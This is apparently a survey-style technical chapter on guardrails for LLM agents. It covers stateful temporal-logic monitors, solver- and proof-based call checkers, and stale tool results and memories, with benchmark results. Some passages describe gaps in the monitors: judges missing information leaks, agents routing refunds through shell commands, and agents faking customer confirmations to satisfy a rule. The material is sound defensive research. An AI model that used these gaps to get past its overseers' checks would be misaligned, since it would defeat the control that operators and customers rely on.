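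The theorem assumes that the monitor raises no false alarms. Without that assumption, a monitor could prevent the leak by blocking every offer after the assistant has read the reasons for the busy slots, but it would also block harmless offers. Developers who cannot accept this can compare runs, either while the assistant is working or in a later audit. They can also prevent the leak by having the assistant write its offer from the free and busy times alone, though this requires an extra run and rules out any legitimate use of the reasons.

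Pandey and colleagues tested nine model judges on leaks of this kind, with 30 trials each. When the judges assessed one action at a time, eight, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged none of the leaks. Kimi K2.6 flagged 3, along with 1 trial that had no leak. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, a message forwarded to an outsider. When the judges read both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17. The paired trials contained only leaks, so they do not show how often the judges would flag harmless differences.

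A model's output varies by chance, so harmless differences are likely. An assistant might offer slot 10 one day and slot 11 the next with an identical calendar. An auditor therefore needs many runs with each version of the calendar, and even these provide only statistical evidence. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7%. The first analysis had reported a leak because the software counted a difference in wording as one, although the assistant had offered the same slots each time.

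To enforce a rule that refund decisions must not depend on a customer's name, the shop would have to run the same request again under a different name and compare the results, because a refusal may look reasonable by itself. None of the six guardrail designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

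## Monitors that remember earlier calls

The refund total in the chairs example is about the simplest state a monitor can keep. More elaborate monitors work the same way. Before a call runs, the monitor computes a verdict from the stored state and the proposed call. After the call runs, it updates the state:

new state = f(old state, call, result)

For the $500 limit, f adds the refund to the customer's daily total only if the payment service confirms it, since a failed refund should not count.

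A developer can write one such counter by hand, but a shop with dozens of rules about order, ownership and approval would need separate code for each, and any of it could contain bugs. Temporal logic gives these rules a common notation, so general-purpose software can compute the state and the verdicts.

### One rule and five calls

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "once", which here means "at some earlier point". Suppose the shop adds two tools. The tool verify_customer checks a customer's email address and postcode, and read_account returns a customer's details. The rule "authenticate before reading an account" then becomes

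always (read_account(c) → once verified(c))

In words, the agent must verify customer c before reading c's account. The monitor's state is the set of customers verified so far.

| | Proposed call | Verified before | Verdict | Result | Verified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_account(Ana) | nobody | Block | none | nobody |
| 2 | verify_customer(Ana) | nobody | Pass | Wrong postcode | nobody |
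| 3 | verify_customer(Ana) | nobody | Pass | Match | Ana |
| 4 | read_account(Ana) | Ana | Pass | Account details | Ana |
| 5 | read_account(Ben) | Ana | Block | none | Ana |

Calls 1 and 4 are identical but receive different verdicts, which is impossible for a stateless check. Call 2 leaves the state unchanged because the verification failed. The monitor blocks call 5 because the agent has verified Ana but not Ben.

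*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a general way to compute the state. The paper's system, ContrAgent, keeps only the part of each rule that the run still has to satisfy. If the rule is "no refund until there is an approval", ContrAgent keeps the whole rule until the approval arrives and then drops it. A refund before the approval would make the rule impossible to satisfy, so ContrAgent blocks the call, redirects the agent to a safe alternative or alerts a person. The computation needed for each check depends on the rules, not on the length of the run.

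This method also handles the shop's rule that an email must follow every refund, which a monitor cannot enforce by blocking calls. After a refund, the remaining rule is "an email must still follow". ContrAgent lets the run continue and reminds the agent of the missing email at the end of the session. If the agent still doesn't send the email, ContrAgent records a violation.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

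| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model both made the agent safer, but they also stopped many permitted tasks. The problem grew with the number of conditions. On tasks with ten or more conditions, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. A newer model would probably follow a long prompt better. SOPBench supplies each procedure as structured conditions, which the team converted directly into rules, whereas a shop would first have to extract its rules from ordinary prose.

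### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks rules with a logic solver. Its rule language has five basic forms. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls to occur in a given order. "Forall" restricts the arguments of every call to a tool, and "Exists" requires at least one call with certain arguments. Developers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not".

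One Agent-C rule for an online shop covers get_order_details, the tool that reads an order. Before calling it, the agent must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. The conversation may not contain the owner's name, so Agent-C retrieves it from the shop's database through a read-only function.

Agent-C translates each rule into a statement about numbered steps. Leaving out some details, this one becomes:

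For every step t, if call(t) = get_order_details(o), then there is an earlier step t′ with call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email and result(t′) = owner(o).

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run so far. It then passes the record and the rules to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver can assume any later steps. If the agent proposes to read an order without having looked up its owner, no later step can supply the missing lookup, so the statements contradict each other and Agent-C rejects the call. The call that an "After" rule requires may still come, so Agent-C tests the rule again when the agent tries to finish.

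How Agent-C handles a rejected call depends on the model. If the model's weights are downloadable, Agent-C controls how the model generates text. It has the model write the tool's name and then each argument, checks each argument's type, and runs the solver once the call is complete. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it back to the tool's name and has the model generate another. This is more than a post-hoc check because it steers the model's output. Commercial services don't give Agent-C this control, so with their models it discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation instead.

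The team tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed every rule.

| Model and tasks | Followed every rule, without → with Agent-C | Completed, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
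| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100% scores follow from the design, since Agent-C runs only calls that satisfy the rules. Task completion is a better test, and it rose in every row, though only slightly for the stronger models. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of runs without Agent-C, but removing these violations raised completion by 1.5 points. The agent usually failed those tasks for other reasons too.

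With Qwen3-32B, agents using the rule language AgentSpec completed 38.7% of the airline tasks, slightly more than those using Agent-C, but they followed every rule in only 79.3% of runs. Agent-C also increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B to 480 seconds, from 333 seconds without a guardrail.

### LeanGuard: a checker with a proof

A monitor can have correct rules and still apply them wrongly because of a bug. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, address this with Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

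1. At least one rule permits this kind of call.
2. The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. Every check ran without an error.

The fourth condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule requires that an order's status not be "cancelled", and the database returns no status. LeanGuard denies the call, whereas a simple comparison would allow it because an empty value does not equal "cancelled".

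The rules can refer to the past with three operators. "Previous" refers to the last relevant event, "once" to any earlier event, and "since" to a condition that has held continuously from some event onwards. A developer can limit each operator to a time window, or to events about the same customer or order.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision matches the meaning of the rules in temporal logic for every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so the check adds no work to individual calls. The proof excludes errors in applying the rules but does not show that the rules themselves are right.

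The team wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, covering its retail, airline and telecom tasks. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks without a guardrail. The team then replayed these 1,390 runs through the rules and found 33 calls that had broken a rule and changed the shop's, airline's or phone company's records. With LeanGuard in place, no call that broke a rule was executed.

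Of the 33 calls, 14 conflicted with the current records, for example by trying to cancel a flight that had already departed. A required earlier step was missing in 17, and 3 broke an outright prohibition, such as the ban on cancelling certain tickets. These add up to 34 because one call both conflicted with the records and lacked a required earlier step. The true number of violations may be higher, since the replay could not check whether customers had consented.

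The 33 calls came from 28 runs, or 2% of all runs. Agents proposed many more forbidden calls, but most failed anyway or changed nothing. For example, 187 calls lacked a required earlier step, and only 17 of them changed a record.

Agents completed fewer tasks with LeanGuard: 68.9% when it refused calls without giving a reason, compared with 72.7% without a guardrail. When it named the failed rule and added a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", they completed 70.9%. The remaining 1.8-point drop is small enough to be chance. If it is real, it amounts to about 25 tasks, compared with 28 runs in which LeanGuard would have prevented a violation. That may be a good trade if the violations are expensive and a person can finish the lost tasks.

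Most of the loss came from the retail tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the hints. A retail rule allowed only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy. It stopped 158 calls, so it may explain part of the loss.

### When the record lacks approvals

A monitor can also check runs after they finish, to find past violations or to test new rules before they go live. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, to agent runs that other researchers recorded. It uses five general rules, such as "an irreversible action needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 harmful runs in one collection and 70.1% of 1,931 in another. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs.

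In the second collection, only 52.4% of the harmful runs triggered an alarm before the harmful call. In another 17.7%, the alarm came at the call itself, when a pre-call check could still block it.

The false alarms came mainly from gaps in the records. In the second collection, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so none of its 6,899 runs contains an approval. The rule about irreversible actions therefore flags every such action and works no better than a list of forbidden words. The records also lack the timestamps needed to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

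A more selective rule used information that the recordings did contain. On the banking tasks, it flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That false-alarm rate is still too high for automatic blocking, though it may be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so both false-alarm rates are rough estimates.

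τ-bench shows that better records are possible. Its agents must ask before they change anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain the customer's permission before the first change. A company that wants to use such rules should log each approval with its time, the person who gave it and the exact action it covers.

### What the guarantees depend on

LeanGuard's proof and Agent-C's solver guarantee only that the calls they check satisfy the written rules, so someone still has to write the right rules. Sankar and colleagues drafted theirs with a language model and corrected them by hand. Their rules covered only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A model judge given the original policy still flagged 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and its hints, compared with 9.7% without a guardrail. The team examined the flagged runs and found that some flags were mistaken,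 but others concerned requirements that the rules left out.

The monitor must also receive every call that matters. If an agent can issue refunds through a shell command, a rule about issue_refund won't cover them. A monitor of tool calls can't catch a false statement in the final answer, such as a promise of a refund that the agent never issued.

Finally, the information behind the verdict must be true. Suppose the shop allows a refund in place of a replacement only after a stock check returns zero. In the lamp case, check_stock returned zero, so a monitor proven to apply the rule correctly would still allow the refund, even if the lamp is on the shelf.

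The agent itself can supply false information. Some rules require the customer's confirmation, and Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool to record it. An agent that misreads "I'll think about it" as a yes could call this tool and satisfy the rule. LeanGuard is designed to take the confirmation from a separate screen, where the customer approves the exact action, and to accept each confirmation only once. In the experiments, however, another model simulated that screen and sometimes produced a wrong confirmation.

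Information that is true when checked can change before the call. Agent-C assumes that no other program modifies the tools' data while the agent works. In a shop where staff and several agents handle the same orders, each order would need the same kind of lock as the refund total.

### Tracking results instead of rules

For some tasks, nobody can write the important rules in advance. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that calculates the return on an investment over many steps. Partway through, the user changes the assumed cost of goods, but the agent keeps using figures based on the old cost, so its final answer is wrong. Every calculation runs without an error, and no rule about permitted calls would catch the mistake.

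StateGuard keeps a record of the analysis outside the conversation. For each stage, it stores the question, the user's requirements, the variables with their versions, the conclusions and the links to earlier stages. These links show whether the stage continues, branches off from, combines or invalidates earlier ones. When the cost changes, StateGuard records that the new stage invalidates the old one and identifies the results that depended on the old stage. It then gives the agent a hint about what to recalculate. If the hint doesn't work, the harness can delete the outdated variables or return to an earlier valid stage.

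In this system, a language model performs the update f. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write the record, run short test programs and decide when to intervene. Ordinary code enforces the order of these steps, but the record can contain kinds of errors that a running total cannot.

LongDS is a benchmark with 2,225 questions in 68 long data analyses. With StateGuard, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on LongDS rose from 44.5% to 54.1%, a net gain of about 212 correct answers, and that of GPT-5.5 rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 33.6% on business data but fell from 43.9% to 42.3% on sports data. An intervention can also spoil an analysis that was going well.

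The quality of the record mattered more than having a second model. DeepSeek's accuracy was 43.2% when the second model kept free-form notes, slightly below its score without help, and 40.8% when the second model gave hints without maintaining or verifying a record. An untrained version of StateGuard reached 47.5%, so a developer who builds one from prompts alone should expect a smaller gain than the trained version provides.

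Errors still spread from one stage to the next. Without StateGuard, DeepSeek's error rate was 62.6 points higher on questions that depended on an earlier wrong answer than on other questions. With StateGuard, it was 56.7 points higher.

### Looking ahead and substituting an action

After a monitor blocks a call, the agent still needs a better one, and a guardrail can sometimes find it. Sankar and colleagues tested a search that changes the arguments of a refused call until the rules allow it. The search found a permitted version for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had refused because of their arguments. Most of the changes sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only on recorded refusals, so the experiment does not show whether the substitutes would have helped the agents.

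Sometimes a guardrail has to act before any rule is broken. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues describe a shopping agent with a $50 budget. Its cart contains seven items worth $469.89, and it can remove at most five before checkout. The table tracks an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column, calculated from the prices, shows the lowest total the agent could still reach with its remaining removals.

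| Removal | Price of removed item | Total in cart | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

Every removal lowers the total, so a check on individual steps would not flag any of them. But after the third removal, the agent can no longer meet the budget. A check at checkout would come too late, because the agent would have no removals left.

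The guardrail in the paper, ReGuard, estimates how far the agent can stay from failure if it makes the best possible choices from now on:

safety value = max over strategies (min over time (margin))

The margin is the distance from failure, which here is the budget minus the total at checkout. After the second removal, the best possible margin is $50 − $31.46 = $18.54. After the third, it is −$0.99. ReGuard lets an action through if the estimated value stays positive. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest value.

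Computing this value exactly is easy for seven items but rarely possible in practice, so Pandya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to estimate it from simulated runs. When the trained model chose the removals itself, it met the budget in 7 of 8 carts. GPT-4o also met it in 7 without special training, and Llama 3.1 8B met it in 5, but eight carts are too few to rank the models.

In a larger test, ReGuard steered a simulated car using a text description of the obstacles. The car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% when GPT-5 steered on its lowest reasoning setting. Another guardrail in the test recognised only immediate collisions. Adding a separate model to steer the car away hardly helped, because the warning often came too late to avoid a collision.

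ReGuard needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, and it was trained for one fixed definition of failure. Few shops have such a simulator for their customers, and their refund policies may change every few months. The action ReGuard substitutes can also be wrong. In the driving test, it often overestimated its ability to recover, so it allowed some actions it could not correct later.

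## Judging whether information is still current

A tool result can be correct when the agent receives it and wrong by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose check_stock returns 0 lamps at 2 p.m., and the agent asks whether the customer will accept a refund to the original card. The customer agrees at 3 p.m. If a delivery arrived at 2:30, the shop now has the lamp the customer wanted. The agent has to decide whether to check the stock again before it refunds the €40.

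A filter that reads only the text of the result cannot make this decision, because "0 units" is the same text at 2 p.m. and at 3 p.m. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on choices such as whether to reuse a stored result or whether a job can still meet its deadline. Without the elapsed time, the model chose correctly in 55% of cases. A version trained with timestamps in its prompt reached 98.9%. Wrong times can do more harm than missing ones, since another version, which received the time through a separate channel, fell to 33% when it was given the wrong times.

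### Expiry times

The simplest remedy is to record when each response arrived and how long it may be used. Before the agent relies on the response, ordinary code compares the two:

current time − time of response ≤ expiry time

If the response is too old, the harness requests a new one. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple checks like this because it is more transparent and reliable than a model.

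Some tools put a time limit on what they return. A login token or a link to a private file, for example, may stop working after a few minutes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks with such items, using a simulated clock. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs. Most of the tasks also required the agent to copy a long code exactly, so the score does not measure timing alone.

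The team then let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It succeeded in 8 with a hint naming the earlier mistake and in 6 without one. The hints did not help with timing mistakes, since a message that the agent waited too long does not specify what to do next. Wang and colleagues suggest machine-readable expiry times and code that enforces waiting periods. A wrapper that reads the expiry time can replace an expired token before the agent uses it.

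Models can also follow an expiry date written in plain text. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026), three recent models received dated notes and an instruction to confirm anything that might no longer be current. All three acted on all 30 notes written the same day and asked for confirmation on all 30 notes that had explicitly expired.

Most tool results come without an expiry time, so the developer has to choose one. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores tool results and reuses them when the agent repeats a call. In a test on film recommendations, where over 40% of the calls were repeats, reuse cut the average response time from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds. But the paper calls a single expiry time for all results "either wasteful or unsafe". It suggests defaults of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for calculations and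 3,600 for stable knowledge. The default for actions such as sending a message is 0, so the system never returns an old result instead of performing the action.

A language model can sort calls into these groups. DeepSeek V3's suggested expiry times matched human labels for 92% of 50 requests. But those labels were estimates, and Zhai and colleagues did not measure how long the results actually stayed true.

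### Why one expiry time is not enough

A half-life makes the problem concrete. Here it means the time after which a result has a 50% chance of still being correct. If the chance of a change is the same in every minute, then

chance that the result is still correct = (1/2)^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose seat availability on a popular flight has a half-life of 20 minutes and a customer's postal address has a half-life of five years. An hour is three half-lives for the seat data, so the chance that it is still correct is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

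| Information | Half-life | Chance of being correct after one hour | Age at which the chance falls to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat availability | 20 minutes | 12.5% | 89 seconds |
| Postal address | 5 years | 99.998% | 135 days |

The agent could offer seats that are probably gone if the expiry time were one hour, but it would look up the same address repeatedly during a single conversation if the expiry time were 89 seconds.

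The right threshold also depends on the cost of a mistake. Checking again is worthwhile when

(chance that the result is outdated) × (cost of acting on it) > cost of another lookup

A stock lookup costs the shop almost nothing, so the agent should repeat it before a refund even if the count has probably not changed. The earlier count may be good enough to answer a casual question about whether the shop sells lamps.

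Some agent systems use formulas of this kind. *Springdrift* (2026) reduces its confidence in stored facts with a default half-life of 30 days. At that rate, confidence in a stock count would still be at 99.9% after an hour, which is too high for a popular product. *Chronofy* (2026) sets a separate decay rate for each type of fact and requires new data when confidence falls below a threshold. It also rates each step of the model's reasoning by the least current fact behind it, so a step that relies on a fresh price and an old stock count is rated by the stock count.

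Even separate half-lives are approximations, because the formula uses a constant rate of change. Stock changes quickly during a sale and hardly at all while the shop is closed. A developer could estimate the rate from the shop's logs by measuring how often successive lookups give different counts, and use a shorter half-life on busy days.

### Can a model judge the age of a result?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether a model that is given the time can decide for itself if an earlier tool result is still current. Its 76 scenarios range from stock counts to lists of United Nations members. GPT-4o wrote conversations for each scenario based on examples the team wrote, and 1,864 trajectories remained after automatic and human filtering. In each one, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks a question that the old result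 might answer.

The team made three versions of every trajectory, which differed only in the time before that last question. The gaps varied around these averages:

| How quickly the information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Store locations | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Product stock | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

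This produced 5,592 samples. At least five people judged each one, choosing a direct answer, a new tool call, or a slight preference for either. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 with a clear result. People preferred a direct answer in 1,904 of them and a new call in 1,112. The labels show when people would want a fresh lookup, not necessarily when the information had changed.

The main score averages how often the model calls the tool when people want a call and how often it answers directly when they do not. An agent that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, even though the team had removed the unclear cases.

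Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, including when people considered the old result good enough. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed, so they may have been using the number of messages to judge how much time had passed. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

Cheng and colleagues tried several remedies:

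- Stating the elapsed time directly, for example "2 minutes passed", improved the score by at most 4 points over timestamps alone, and for most models not at all.
- A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect.
- A longer prompt with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. One example explained that wet soil cannot dry out in five minutes but will have dried somewhat after four days.
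- Training on the human preferences greatly improved all five small models that the team trained. The test used scenarios that were absent from the training data, so the models had learned more than a list of answers.

The tested models, which also included GPT-4o, date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may judge elapsed time better. Training is also not a post-hoc guardrail, and a developer who uses a commercial model may not be able to train it.

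### Knowing the time and using it

These results leave two possible explanations for an outdated answer: the agent may not know the current time, or it may know the time and fail to use it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, separated the two with newer models. In one of their simulated conversations, in Chinese, a user has booked a medical check-up for May 6, with notes that include advice to fast beforehand. The user returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. An agent that overlooks the date will tell the user to prepare for an appointment that was a month ago.

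Five models could call a clock tool, and the four that showed their reasoning called it in 105 of 112 conversations after the appointment date. But 42 of the 92 answers that followed a clock call and received a clear grade still treated the appointment as upcoming.

The team then supplied the time in different ways and compared the answers with those from the same conversations without it. The table shows how many answers treated the past appointment as upcoming.

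| Information supplied | Matched conversations | Outdated answers before | Outdated answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Result of a clock call | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Both dates and a statement that the appointment date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

Supplying the date removed more than half of the errors, so missing time information explains part of the problem. The remaining errors came from models that had the date but did not apply it. With the current date supplied, 120 of 346 answers were outdated, and in 116 of those the model's reasoning included a statement that the date had passed. Difficulty with calendar arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because the same four models correctly answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates.

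This contradiction between reasoning and answer varied greatly by model, appearing in 58 of 87 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash but in none of 84 from its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A longer absence did not help the models catch the error. When the harness supplied the clock result, outdated answers rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

Telling the model that the date had passed worked much better than giving it the elapsed times used in the earlier study, probably because it left less for the model to work out. A model that reads "2 minutes passed" still has to judge whether a stock count could be out of date after two minutes.

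But the statement also led to a new mistake. In 102 of 189 answers, the model used words that suggested the appointment had taken place, although the user might have missed or moved it. The count includes some cautious phrasing, so the true number of unsupported assumptions is lower. A wrapper that adds such a statement should also say that the outcome is unknown.

### What a wrapper can supply

A wrapper can fully solve the problem of missing time by stamping each response with the time it arrived, while the harness adds the current time to each message. If the developer has set an expiry time for the tool, the wrapper can also check whether the response has expired. In the lamp example, the agent would then read "this stock count is 60 minutes old and expired after 1 minute" instead of two timestamps.

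The model may ignore a note, so for the refund, the shop can add a pre-call check that blocks issue_refund unless the latest stock count for that product is less than a minute old. This is an ordering rule with a time limit, which a stateful monitor can enforce. At 3 p.m., the check would block the refund and return a message that a new stock count is needed. The agent would call check_stock again, find the newly delivered lamps and offer the customer one.

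If the agent makes no tool call and just repeats at 3 p.m. that the lamp is out of stock, neither the check on issue_refund nor the wrapper around check_stock runs. An output filter could catch the statement if it had access to the recorded times and could match the statement to the stock count behind it. That matching is easy for a number in a fixed field but may need a model for ordinary prose.

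### New responses with old content

An expiry time measures the age of the response, but the information in it may be much older. *Claw-Eval* includes a task in which a user cannot connect to the company's private network. The knowledge base returns one article on how to install a program called FortiClient and another explaining that the company is replacing it with GlobalProtect. Both responses arrive at once and without an error, so a timestamp from the wrapper would mark both as current. A retry returns the same outdated article, and retrying also failed to help with outdated data in AgentCheck.

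The benchmark's tasks include several deliberate faults of this kind. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task three times. A run passed if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1.

| Fault | What the agent encounters | Models that passed all three runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | An article about a program that the company is replacing | 2 of 14 | 0.70 |
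| Contradictory services | To-do items due on days that the calendar shows as full | 0 of 14 | 0.22 |
| Ambiguous instruction | A request to notify "Manager Zhang", when three contacts have that surname | 3 of 14 | 0.25 |
| Partly corrupted state | Scheduled jobs with several faults, including a clean-up job that someone disabled by mistake | 10 of 14 | 0.75 |

The average of 0.70 on the outdated article is close to the pass mark, so many runs must have earned much of the credit. The models were more unreliable than incapable on this task. The task with contradictory services was much harder, and no model passed any run of it. That task also gives credit for a plan to reschedule the work, so an agent could notice the conflict and still fail. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, passed all three runs on 75.2% of the benchmark's general tasks, compared with 70.8% for Opus 4.6, but this gain does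 not show whether it handles these faults better.

A wrapper could detect the outdated article if the knowledge base recorded a review date or a link from each article to its replacement. The link is more useful because an article's age doesn't reliably indicate whether it is correct. Without either, the wrapper has to compare the contents of the two articles, which usually requires a model.

A wrapper around either the to-do list or the calendar would find nothing wrong, because each is consistent by itself. A check with access to both could look up every due date in the calendar and flag any that fall on days with no free time, but the developer would have to think of that comparison in advance. The check also could not resolve the conflict, since the task may really be due on the day of an all-day training course. The agent would still have to propose another date or ask the user which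 commitment can move.

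## Stored memories that are no longer true

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that returning users don't have to repeat themselves. Suppose a customer called Ana asks a shop's agent in March to deliver her orders to her office at 12 Mill Street, and the agent saves the address. In June she mentions that she is starting a new job. In September she orders a lamp, and the agent replies that it will arrive at 12 Mill Street on Friday.

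This reply would pass a groundedness check, because the stored note contains exactly that address. The note was true when the agent wrote it, but Ana has since changed jobs, and the lamp is on its way to her former employer. An expiry time is unlikely to help, since most addresses stay correct for years. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that filtering the current prompt cannot repair such errors, because the harmful information is already in the store. The paper, a survey of 435 works, also found that researchers have paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it.

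### How a memory goes wrong

In a typical memory system, a language model reads each finished session and writes short notes to a store outside the conversation. In a later session, the harness searches the store for notes that resemble the user's request and adds the best matches, often about ten, to the prompt. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, tests these steps separately because a wrong final answer does not reveal which step failed. Ana's parcel could go astray at any of them:

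| Step | What happens | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A model turns the conversation into notes | It records a single delivery to the office as a permanent preference |
| Updating | The system compares new information with stored notes | It saves the new job as a separate note and leaves the address unchanged |
| Retrieval | A search selects notes for the current request | A question about delivery matches the address note but not the job note |
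| Use | The agent answers from the selected notes | The prompt contains both notes, but the agent uses the old address |

### Old and new versions side by side

If Ana had given the shop a new address, the memory store might contain two delivery notes. A similarity search cannot reliably put the current one first, because both mention Ana and deliveries. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. For questions about the current value, the search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

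Retrieving the new version of a fact does not guarantee that the model will use it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) tested two models by giving them four numbered statements per question and telling them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer gave the old value. The models' training may explain part of this, because the updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. For example, one update named Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*.

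Complete memory systems have the same problem. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) examines a longer version of this test, with about 262,000 tokens of numbered facts and a prompt stating that newer facts have larger numbers. The best published score for a memory or retrieval system was 54% on questions about a single fact. None of the 22 published systems scored above 7% on questions that combine several facts.

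Reddy and Challaram then tested different ways of having GPT-4o-mini answer from the same ten retrieved facts. When the model answered directly, it was right 61% of the time. When it first listed every fact that matched the question and ordinary code picked the one with the highest number, it was right 82% of the time. Accuracy was also 82% when the model picked from its own list, so comparing the numbers was not the main difficulty. The model did worse when it had to find the relevant facts, ignore its training and apply the rule all at once. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, which may account for some of the gap.

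However, the newest fact is not always the right one to use. On 45 questions about updates in long chats, the listing method got 26 right and the direct method 29, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the questions that only the direct method got right was about a previous status, which the newest fact cannot provide. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: a new state replaces an old one, a user corrects a mistake, or both statements are true in different contexts. As an example of the third kind, Ana might want parcels delivered to the office on weekdays and to her home on Saturdays.

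Dates can mislead a model too. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside a current calendar entry. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the plain note but always followed the most misleading version, which appeared newer than the calendar entry. A memory system could accidentally create such a note by rewriting an old one and stamping it with today's date.

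### Changes that nobody states

Ana never said that her delivery address had changed, so nothing in the store directly contradicts the old note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and tests it with 400 scenarios. In some, the user's later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In others, the later remark is about something else but affects the earlier fact, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Both remarks appear within up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

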